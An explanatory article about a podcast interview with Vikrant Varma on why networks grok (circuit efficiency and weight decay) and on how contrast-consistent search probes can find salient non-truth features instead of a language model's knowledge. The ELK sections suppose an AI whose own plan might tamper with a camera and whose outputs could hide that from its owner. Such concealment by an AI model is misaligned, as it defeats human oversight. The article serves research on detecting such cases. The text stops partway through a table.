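# Vikrant Varma on AXRP: grokking, circuit efficiency and unsupervised knowledge discovery

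## The interview and the two findings it re-examines

The AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) is a series of long interviews about research on catastrophic risks from AI. In episode 29, released on 25 April 2024, host Daniel Filan talks to Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, about two papers Varma co-wrote in 2023. Each paper re-examines a result that had surprised the field.

One of those results is grokking, in which a small neural network that fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones starts answering the new ones correctly after much more training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism, in which the generalising one produces more confident answers for the same total size of weights. The other result is contrast-consistent search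 (CCS), a method that seemed to extract a language model's knowledge without being given correct answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) reports that CCS can find something other than knowledge.

Varma came to research from software engineering. He joined DeepMind around 2019, was working on its alignment team about a year later, and by 2024 was technical lead of its work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers use these tools to rewrite a network's internal numbers as a much longer list with few active entries, hoping that each entry matches a recognisable concept. Varma told Filan he had picked his early projects largely because an engineer without much research experience could contribute to them.

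### Logits, losses and weights

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights so that the network's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, get closer to the correct ones. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, to check whether the network generalises or has only memorised the training data.

When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the network gives each answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the training data. If there are two possible answers, with logits of 2 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, the right answer gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling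 the logits to 4 and 0 raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02, although the top-scoring answer stays the same. So even a network that gets every training example right can lower its loss further by enlarging its logits, and larger weights will usually do that.

Weight decay pushes the other way. The parameter norm is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and weight decay is a penalty on its square. Varma and colleagues write the total that training minimises as

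loss = cross-entropy loss + α × ½ (parameter norm)²

where α sets how heavily large weights count. They use the word circuit for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. One network can hold several.

### Grokking, and how a network adds on a circle

A group at OpenAI came across grokking in 2021. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of mathematical operations from a portion of their entries. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so the network could learn any structure only from the examples. In the best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, they saw very little evidence of generalisation until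 100,000 steps, and accuracy approached perfection only near a million.

Varma, recalling the result for Filan, put the extra training at about ten times. In that run it was closer to a thousand, partly because Power and colleagues had switched off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of data. On one table, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training data, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On a few operations the networks never generalised. On one cubic formula, for example, they only memorised, even with 95% of the table to train on.

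Much of the later work uses a simpler task, addition modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 is 37 past a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training sums early and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test sums after around 10,000 passes through the data. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same modulus and split.

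The network was small enough to take apart. Nanda and colleagues found that, once it had grokked, it added by rotation:

1. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The first layer turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa, and does the same for b. With only 113 possible inputs, a lookup table is enough for this.
2. The middle layers multiply these coordinates and combine the products by two school identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at the angle of the sum. A sum of 113 or more has made some extra full turns and lands exactly where its remainder would.
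3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer turns the point back by c and scores it as cos(w(a+b−c)). Cosine peaks at 1 when the angle is zero, so for 100 + 50 the highest score goes to 37.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step is needed because one circle barely separates the candidates. At k = 1, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, while 36 and 38 score 0.998. Nanda explained to Filan in an earlier episode that softmax is poor at picking out the highest score when the scores are this close. The main network in the study used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The correct answer scores 1 at all five, while 38 averages about −0.39 if the five are weighted equally.

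Nanda and colleagues found direct evidence for this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the other components had been making the predictions worse. Deleting the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

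Networks can also add without using rotation. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares this rotation-based "Clock" circuit with a "Pizza" circuit that other researchers identified in 2023, which adds the two points' coordinates directly instead of adding their angles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the training settings can determine which mechanism a network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still found evidence for the Clock circuit. On a measure where an earlier Clock network had scored 0.85 and a Pizza network 0.17, its own networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Multiplication seems to work similarly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer turns it into addition using logarithms, and Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the multiplication and addition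 tables are equivalent in this way.

### Reading a model's knowledge without labels

The second paper starts from cases where, unlike in modular addition, nobody can check the network's answers. Varma gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video very well, and so must have some representation of what is happening in the scene. The camera's owner wants to know whether the house is safe. If an adversary tricks the sensor, a powerful enough model would represent the trick internally, but its predicted frames would look normal because the tricked sensor will record normal frames. The owner therefore couldn't learn about the trick from the model's output.

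Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In their example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief or the AI's own plan might tamper with the camera watching it. Christiano and colleagues argue that training the model to answer questions about the scene, using cases that people understand well enough to label, could produce either of two reporters that do equally well in training. One translates what the model has worked out, and the other predicts what a human would believe after watching the video. They give different answers only where the human is fooled, and no reliable labels exist for those cases. Any mistakes in the labels favour the reporter that imitates the human.

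CCS was an early attempt to work without any labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) apply a probe to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from those numbers and leaves the language model unchanged.

Burns and colleagues start with contrast pairs, such as two copies of a film review, one ending "this review is positive" and the other "this review is negative". Exactly one ending is true. They run both copies through the model and record the activations. To remove the most obvious difference between the two sets of activations, which comes from the wording of the ending, they subtract the average of all the "positive" activations from each "positive" one, and do the same for the "negative" ones. They hope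 that the main difference left is truth.

A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for its output on the "positive" copy and p⁻ for its output on the "negative" one. Training adjusts the probe to make the following as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

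CCS loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term encourages consistency by penalising the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its opposite don't add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy this term. The second term encourages confidence by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both would have a loss of 0.25.

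The prediction is based on the average of two estimates that the review is positive, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. An average above 0.5 means "positive", and anything else means "negative". Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "positive". Swapping the two outputs, to 0.2 and 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe stands for true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. This is a small use of labels in a method meant to need none, though they describe a way to choose between the readings without labels in principle.

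They tried CCS on six language models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. The experiment closest to ELK put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to make the model answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed about level, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model.

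All of this depends on the assumption that few features of a text besides its truth will satisfy the two terms of the loss. Varma and his co-authors dispute that assumption.

### Why Varma counts such puzzles as safety research

Filan asked why anyone worried about dangerous AI should care about grokking, which appears in toy settings but not, as far as he knew, in training runs people care about. Varma thought an alignment researcher in 2021 could have had two reasons. First, grokking resembles, on the surface, a feared scenario in which a network behaves normally and then, after a sudden insight, starts to behave very differently. Second, it was a confusing fact about deep learning at a time when a better understanding of the field would have been welcome. The second reason drew him in. A good explanation might show what kinds of programs training tends to find, and so how a real network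 will behave in new situations.

He separates this "science of deep learning" from mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of networks, though he admits the distinction is simplified. Nanda's work on the addition network is interpretability because it showed which circuit a particular network used. The science of deep learning would let researchers predict what to expect in general from a given training process on a given dataset. Varma considers it important, tractable and neglected, a view he credits largely to his co-author Rohin Shah. He suggested that companies underinvest in it because the work is risky and slow to produce results. Filan objected that a firm that wants profit has no obvious reason to be less patient than a researcher who wants safety, and Varma conceded that he was guessing. ELK appeals to him because methods that will still work on superintelligent systems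 need years of preparation, and it will be late to start once the problem becomes serious.

Varma expressed "a lot of uncertainty" about whether such research also helps to build more powerful AI. He finds it plausible that developers will approach human-level systems about as fast as they can in any case, so that a paper on grokking changes little, and that the hope lies in a coordinated slowdown once they get there. He also felt sympathy for the argument that people concerned about safety should do this sort of work in secret, although both papers were published. Nanda had gone further in his own interview with Filan, saying it would not surprise him if getting good at the science of deep learning turned out to be bad for safety on balance. But he worried less about publishing general insights of this kind than about work that helps to debug the largest models.

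## How circuit efficiency explains grokking, and how it has been tested

Larger logits lower a network's training loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by this balance. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits for a given parameter norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, the more efficient one produces the same logits with a lower penalty, so training can keep reducing the loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other.

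The explanation needs three ingredients:

- The network can fit the training data either with a memorising circuit or with a generalising one.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- Training develops the generalising circuit more slowly.

Memorisation then dominates early on, and test accuracy rises only when the network shifts its weights to the slower circuit.

Varma and colleagues used a simulation much simpler than a real network to check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table that gives the right answers on the training data. The generaliser's table is also right on the test data, where the memoriser's is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only how strongly each table counts. That strength is the product of two numbers, one of which starts at zero. The other starts at 1 for the memoriser but at 0.005 for the generaliser,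 so the generaliser's strength grows far more slowly.

The simulation grokked when the generaliser had a norm of 1 and the memoriser a norm of 2. The generaliser grew significantly only from around step 2,500, then took over from the memoriser, and the total norm fell. When the researchers raised the generaliser's norm to 4, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they restored the original norms but let both circuits learn at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

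### How weight decay divides a network between circuits

Varma and colleagues proved a theorem about whether the less efficient circuit should disappear when the circuits give identical logits on the training data. Let P be a circuit's parameter norm at strength 1, and suppose that multiplying its parameters by c multiplies its logits by c to the power k. In a simple network without bias terms, k is the number of layers. At strength w, the circuit then has norm P × w^(1/k), and its weight-decay penalty is proportional to P² × w^(2/k). The cross-entropy loss depends only on the total strength of all the circuits, so training has to divide that total in the way that minimizes the weight-decay penalty.

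If k is above 2, each extra unit of strength costs less than the one before, and it is cheapest to give everything to the most efficient circuit. At exactly 2 the cost per unit is constant, and the most efficient circuit again takes everything. Below 2, each extra unit costs more, so the best division is a mixture in which the next unit would cost the same in every circuit. This happens when P² × w^(2/k − 1) is equal for all of them, or

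w ∝ P^(−2k/(2−k))

The simulation used k = 1.2, which makes the exponent −2.4/0.8 = −3. A circuit with a norm of 1 therefore gets 8 times the strength of a circuit with a norm of 2. Filan compared the two cases to investing, where it is better to put all the money into the best option if returns are increasing and to spread it if they are diminishing.

A mixture leaves some memorisation in place even when there is plenty of data. Varma therefore predicted that, if k is small enough, a network that has grokked should keep a small but lasting gap between its training and test performance. This prediction is not in the paper, and he had thought of it only a few days before the interview. He said that such a gap does exist, and that measurements of the two efficiencies should let one calculate it at any dataset size. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives a lasting gap for a much simpler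 linear model with weight decay. Since a linear model has no separate circuits to compete, the existence of a gap is only weak evidence for Varma's theory, and correctly calculating its size would be much stronger evidence.

### The critical dataset size and four predictions

The theory also needs an explanation of why generalising circuits are more efficient. Suppose a network has found the most efficient way to fit a set of examples, and the researchers add one more. If the network generalises, it already gets the new example right and can stay as it is, but if it memorises, it probably gets the example wrong and has to change. The new solution can't be more efficient than the old one, because it also fits the original examples, and the old one was the most efficient way to fit those. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalisation shouldn't.

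With only a handful of examples, memorising is presumably more efficient than building a general method. The two become equally efficient at a larger size, called the critical dataset size. For some tasks, though, memorising might stay more efficient even with every possible example in the training data. That would fit the results of Power and colleagues, whose networks memorised a cubic formula but never generalised. The critical size depends on the relative efficiency of the two circuits, so it shouldn't change with the strength of weight decay.

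Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113.

Varma and his colleagues first tested the predictions about efficiency. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels, which have no pattern to generalise from. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks where more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. As they had predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when the dataset grew, and generalising networks didn't. But efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. Random labels are also an imperfect substitute for real sums, because a network that memorises real sums can be more efficient by giving a + b and b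 + a the same answer, which doesn't work with random labels.

The next two predictions concerned ungrokking. The researchers trained a network on all 12,769 sums until it answered perfectly, then continued training it on a subset. Below the critical size, memorising is more efficient, so the network should go back to it. Its accuracy on the removed sums fell to near zero once the subset was small enough, and the drop was sharp. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory requires. Ungrokking was also clear on nine further tasks, and for most of them the transition did not depend on weight decay.

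The last prediction was semi-grokking, in which delayed generalisation stops at middling accuracy because the two circuits are evenly matched. The theory allows this but doesn't require it, since one circuit would displace the other if k were 2 or more. The researchers trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end, and one case settled at 83%. Many others paused at middling accuracy before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that a more efficient generalising circuit had formed.

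Ungrokking is the most telling of these results. Reviewers asked how it differed from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on new material. Varma answered that in ungrokking the network trains on no new material, and that the theory predicts a sharp threshold unaffected by weight decay.

It also counts against some rival explanations. If grokking happened just because a network had found the right representation of numbers, removing examples shouldn't undo it, because the network would already have that representation. If the network had reached the generalising circuit by a random walk, there is no particular reason why a smaller dataset would move it away. Other researchers had attributed grokking to sudden spikes in the training loss, but most of the networks in these experiments grokked without spikes. A proposal that large starting weights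 cause the delay is easier to reconcile with circuit efficiency, because large weights could be why the generalising circuit is learned slowly.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory predicts that ungrokking has a sharp threshold, the critical dataset size, and that weight decay doesn't move it, but it doesn't predict the exact size. Varma at first told Filan that it could predict this too, but when Filan questioned the claim, Varma agreed that it couldn't.

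The critical size depends on the model and its starting point, not only on the task. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Larger models also grok with less data, according to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024).

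Some published thresholds may also reflect how long the researchers waited. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained on 25% or less of the table for modular addition and subtraction did not grok within 15,000 to 30,000 passes through the data. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples, only 12% of its table, and it generalised after about 18 million passes.

The theory treats the two circuits as separate until their logits are added, which Varma called "completely unrealistic". He said that in real networks, much of the parameter norm comes from the same weights during memorisation and after generalisation, with far more overlap than expected by chance. He thought the circuits might be closer to cannibalising each other than to being turned up and down. He defended the simplification by saying that its predictions came true.

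Varma has only a sketch of why the generalising circuit develops slowly, which he credits to a 2022 blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A network can memorise examples separately, and each one helps immediately. The generalising circuit needs several parts that are useful only together. If its output is the product of two small numbers, increasing either one has little effect until the other has grown, so progress is slow, then fast, and then levels off. Varma added that a faint version of the circuit probably has to exist in the random starting weights, or training would have nothing to strengthen.

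A later experiment supports the idea that slow learning causes the delay. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the delay as a search for the subspace (a restricted set of directions) that contains the general solution. Starting networks in that subspace, with nothing else changed, cut the median time to grok from 64,050 steps to 150. The delay also vanished in the toy simulation once the generaliser no longer learned slowly.

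Filan also saw a tension between the theory and the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which test accuracy jumps when the network clears away what it memorised, some time after the generalising circuit has formed. Varma replied that the network's answer changes only when the right logit overtakes the wrong one, so a generalising circuit can grow for a long time without visible effect while memorisation still produces larger logits for wrong answers. In the toy model, accuracy would then jump from 0 to 100% in a single step. Real networks pass through intermediate values because the generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others, and full accuracy comes only once the memorised answers are gone. Varma accepted that the theory mostly describes where training ends up and explains little about how it gets there.

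### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and his colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, while networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is inherently biased toward efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this bias. Grokking would then be slower without weight decay but still possible.

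Later experiments agree that weight decay matters a great deal. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports these results for arithmetic modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
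| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, stronger weight decay makes grokking happen earlier, as Varma expected. The failures at the highest values occur because the penalty is strong enough to interfere with learning, a case the theory doesn't cover. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern in a network of about 12,000 parameters adding modulo 10. The network grokked in 90% of runs at a weight decay of 0.1 and in none at 1.0, but also in 20% of runs with no weight decay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with a standard algorithm for up to 15,000 passes grokked in every run that had weight decay and fitted the training data, and in no run without weight decay.

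The parameter norm usually falls between memorisation and generalisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 runs, and in all 14 that had a real delay, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks with the same settings grok at norms within a few percent of each other. A falling norm fits Varma's explanation that an efficient circuit replaces an inefficient one, but it also fits other explanations, because weight decay shrinks weights anyway.

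The clearest counterexamples come from networks whose norm rises while they grok. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, with no weight decay and a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy. It grokked as its norm increased. In their account, the network starts in a "lazy" phase, in which it fits the data using the features it started with, and generalises when it enters a "rich" phase and learns new ones. A number that scales the network's output controls how lazy it is. By changing that number, they could make grokking more dramatic or remove it, including in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied.

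These cases show that grokking doesn't always require a falling norm. The effect of laziness is easier to fit into Varma's theory, because laziness affects how fast a network learns useful features, and slow learning is one of the theory's three ingredients. Kumar and colleagues accept that weight decay may amplify grokking, possibly by pushing networks out of the lazy phase. Researchers still disagree about when weight decay is necessary. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) says that, as far as is known, grokking can't occur without weight decay in regression, where a network predicts quantities instead of categories. But Kumar and colleagues' main example is a regression task without weight decay.

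*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mundane reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. After memorising the data, a network keeps scaling up its logits, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, once the right answer's logit is about 16 or 17 above the others, rounding removes their contribution to the softmax total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the network can no longer learn from the correct answers.

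Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive logits. With this change, networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, while their norms increased substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. A transformer learning subtraction then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

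They conclude that weight decay contributes to grokking mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors it causes. This competes with Varma's reading, though the two are closer than they look. Earlier theory, which both papers cite, shows that in many networks gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to increase the gap between right and wrong logits relative to the parameter norm. That tendency is very nearly a preference for efficiency, and Prieto and colleagues argue that rounding errors stop it early. Their result can therefore be read as supporting the built-in preference that Varma and colleagues suggested. Neither rounding errors nor a transition from lazy to rich training obviously explains why a network would return to memorising when part of its data is removed.

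*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", in which a network without weight decay generalises and then loses the ability after around ten million steps, although its dataset never changes. This is harder to explain by circuit efficiency. The original theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes weight decay, but if gradient descent reliably favoured efficient circuits without weight decay, the collapse shouldn't happen. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody had proposed a unified explanation of grokking by August 2026.

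### Other kinds of efficiency, and language models

Parameter norm may not be the only measure of a circuit's efficiency. Varma suggested that a circuit could also count as efficient if it used fewer parameters, or if it withstood interference from other circuits or the random removal of parts of the network. Filan proposed testing this by finding grokking that doesn't depend on weight decay, continuing training on subsets of the data of different sizes, and looking for a critical size below which the network ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts such a size, provided that training does select the most efficient circuit.

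Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, carried out part of this programme. They replaced the usual penalty with ones that favour sparse weights, most of them zero, or weight matrices with a simpler, low-rank structure. A small penalty of either kind produced grokking if the task had a generalising solution with the favoured property. The ordinary norm could rise as this happened, so they consider it an unreliable sign of generalisation under other penalties. This extends Varma's idea, since a different penalty selects a different kind of efficient solution. They also report that adding layers allows networks to grok or ungrok with no explicit penalty. This is close to Filan's test, though his version requires finding a critical subset size. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) offers similar evidence for another norm, based on the largest single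 weight. It uses this norm to derive how much data modular addition needs, and reports grokking in a transformer with a tiny penalty on it.

Varma and colleagues expect the sharp transition to be rarer in realistic models. The transition requires a slow, efficient group of circuits and a fast, inefficient one, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which differ widely in speed and efficiency. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) goes further, arguing that researchers get grokking on other kinds of data only by starting training with weights much larger than usual.

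Something similar to grokking occurs in language models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They treated a pair as training data if its key phrase appeared in the model's training text, and as test data if it didn't. For five grammatical phenomena, the model learned to handle new phrases well after it could handle the ones it had seen. But the delay alone doesn't show that circuit efficiency caused it.

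*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) casts doubt on whether one circuit replaces another in every case. The transformers it tested followed identical reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and grokking only brought memorised facts into circuits that were already there. Some ways of expanding the training data produced the delayed jump in accuracy without forming a generalising circuit.

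## What contrast-consistent search finds instead of knowledge

Trusting CCS requires assuming that little besides truth satisfies its loss. Sebastian Farquhar, Varma, Zachary Kenton and three colleagues at Google challenged this assumption in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, published in December 2023. They proved that any feature can satisfy the loss, and showed that in practice CCS often finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

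### Any set of answers can have zero loss

Their first theorem takes two lines. Label every question yes or no in any way you like, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Consider a probe whose outputs are p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence term = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h, so it reproduces the labels exactly. In this example, coin tosses decide the labels:

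| Question | Correct answer | Label h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is grass green? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe labels "Cats are mammals" false and "Paris is in Spain" true, but its loss is as low as that of a probe that labels all three statements correctly.

The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the new probe replaces both outputs with 1 minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the average moves from 0.85 to 0.15, which flips the answer. The consistency term stays at 0.01 because the sum of the outputs changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally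 far from 1.

The confidence term needs a small correction for this to work. The original version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so in the example it would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. This biases CCS toward low outputs for no good reason. A probe that had to give the same output every time would have the lowest loss at 0.4 rather than 0.5. Varma and his co-authors square the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.01 both before and after the flip. They also use this version in their experiments.

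The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A CCS probe is linear, so it can express a labelling only if the activations separate the questions in that way, and even then training may find a different probe. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reply that the burden of proof should lie with those who expect linear probes to find knowledge, since nobody has shown why such probes should find knowledge and not many other things too.

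Filan defended CCS by arguing that a model might well keep track of whether a sentence's content is true, since content is most of what a sentence conveys. Varma agreed that truth may often be the most prominent feature of simple statements. Whether CCS works then depends on which features are prominent in a given model and dataset, which only experiments can show.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The researchers worked mainly with Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They also tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. In each experiment they compared an ordinary prompt with one or more altered ones, using 50 random seeds. For CCS, each seed gives the probe a different starting point.

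Besides CCS, the researchers tried two standard methods that need no labels. Both start from the difference between the activations for the two copies of a question. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most and classifies each question by whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters. For comparison, they also used an untrained probe with random weights as a floor and a probe trained on the correct answers as a ceiling.

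In the first experiment, Varma and his colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random, using the same word for both copies of a review. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with the ordinary prompts. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment typically fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

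When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla despite the added words. PCA and k-means still did well, but CCS sometimes found the added word instead of the topic. The added words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, as Varma would expect. He told Filan that a model trained only to predict text has to take a strange word into account, because on the internet more nonsense may follow it.

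The second experiment used a more natural distraction. In the prompt, the researchers introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and after each review they added her opinion, positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. This happened across datasets and in every layer of Chinchilla they tried. With T5-FLAN-XXL, one mention of her opinion had too little effect, so they repeated it, using five mentions in the main comparison.

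The researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion, which is a simpler explanation than that it found Alice's beliefs. Varma added in the interview that the prompt encourages the model to agree with Alice, so the probe could be detecting the model's prediction of the next word. Either way, CCS missed the sentiment, although it was supposed to find the truth even when a model's outputs are misleading. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites the paper for this type of failure, which it calls "salient non-truth features".

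In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. Each prompt contained three examples of Alice answering questions about the topic of a short text, followed by a similar question with two choices. In the altered prompt, she deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, such as classifying an audio company as an animal. Half the test texts were about companies, and the prompt didn't include her answer to any of them.

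On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, though they did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct answer. With both prompts, T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate, while the probes on T5-11B seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company.

This result is the closest to the fear behind ELK, that a method will report someone else's view instead of the model's own, but it also has the weakest support. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate it on a different model, Mistral-7B, where most of their CCS probes stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues also report that a related experiment of their own failed. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping CCS would find those beliefs, but the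 probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. They thought Chinchilla might be too weak to detect the pattern, or their code might have a bug, and most of them still considered their hypothesis 90 to 95% likely to be right.

The fourth experiment varied only the wording of the prompt, without adding a distraction. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The ordinary prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. A second version added instructions to take questions literally, avoid popular myths and decline to comment unless certain. A third presented these as instructions given to a Professor Smith. Both longer prompts made the methods more accurate on Chinchilla, especially PCA and k-means. The pattern was less clear on the other models, and on T5-11B the methods mostly performed at chance.

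Varma and his co-authors argue that instructions like these shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. They took the text from TruthfulQA, which had found that it also improved the answers a model wrote. So the probes may again have been detecting what the model was about to say. Varma thinks the original CCS results don't rule this out either, because CCS would have to beat direct questioning by a large margin to be convincing. It did better by four percentage points in the main comparison by Burns and colleagues.

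### How a linear probe can detect "Banana"

The first experiment contains a puzzle. A probe that noticed only the last word would give the same output for both copies of a review, and its consistency loss would be high. To separate "Banana" from "Shed" with a low loss, it has to give opposite outputs for the two copies, as in the first theorem:

| Label in the copy | Last word | Required output |
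|---|---|---|
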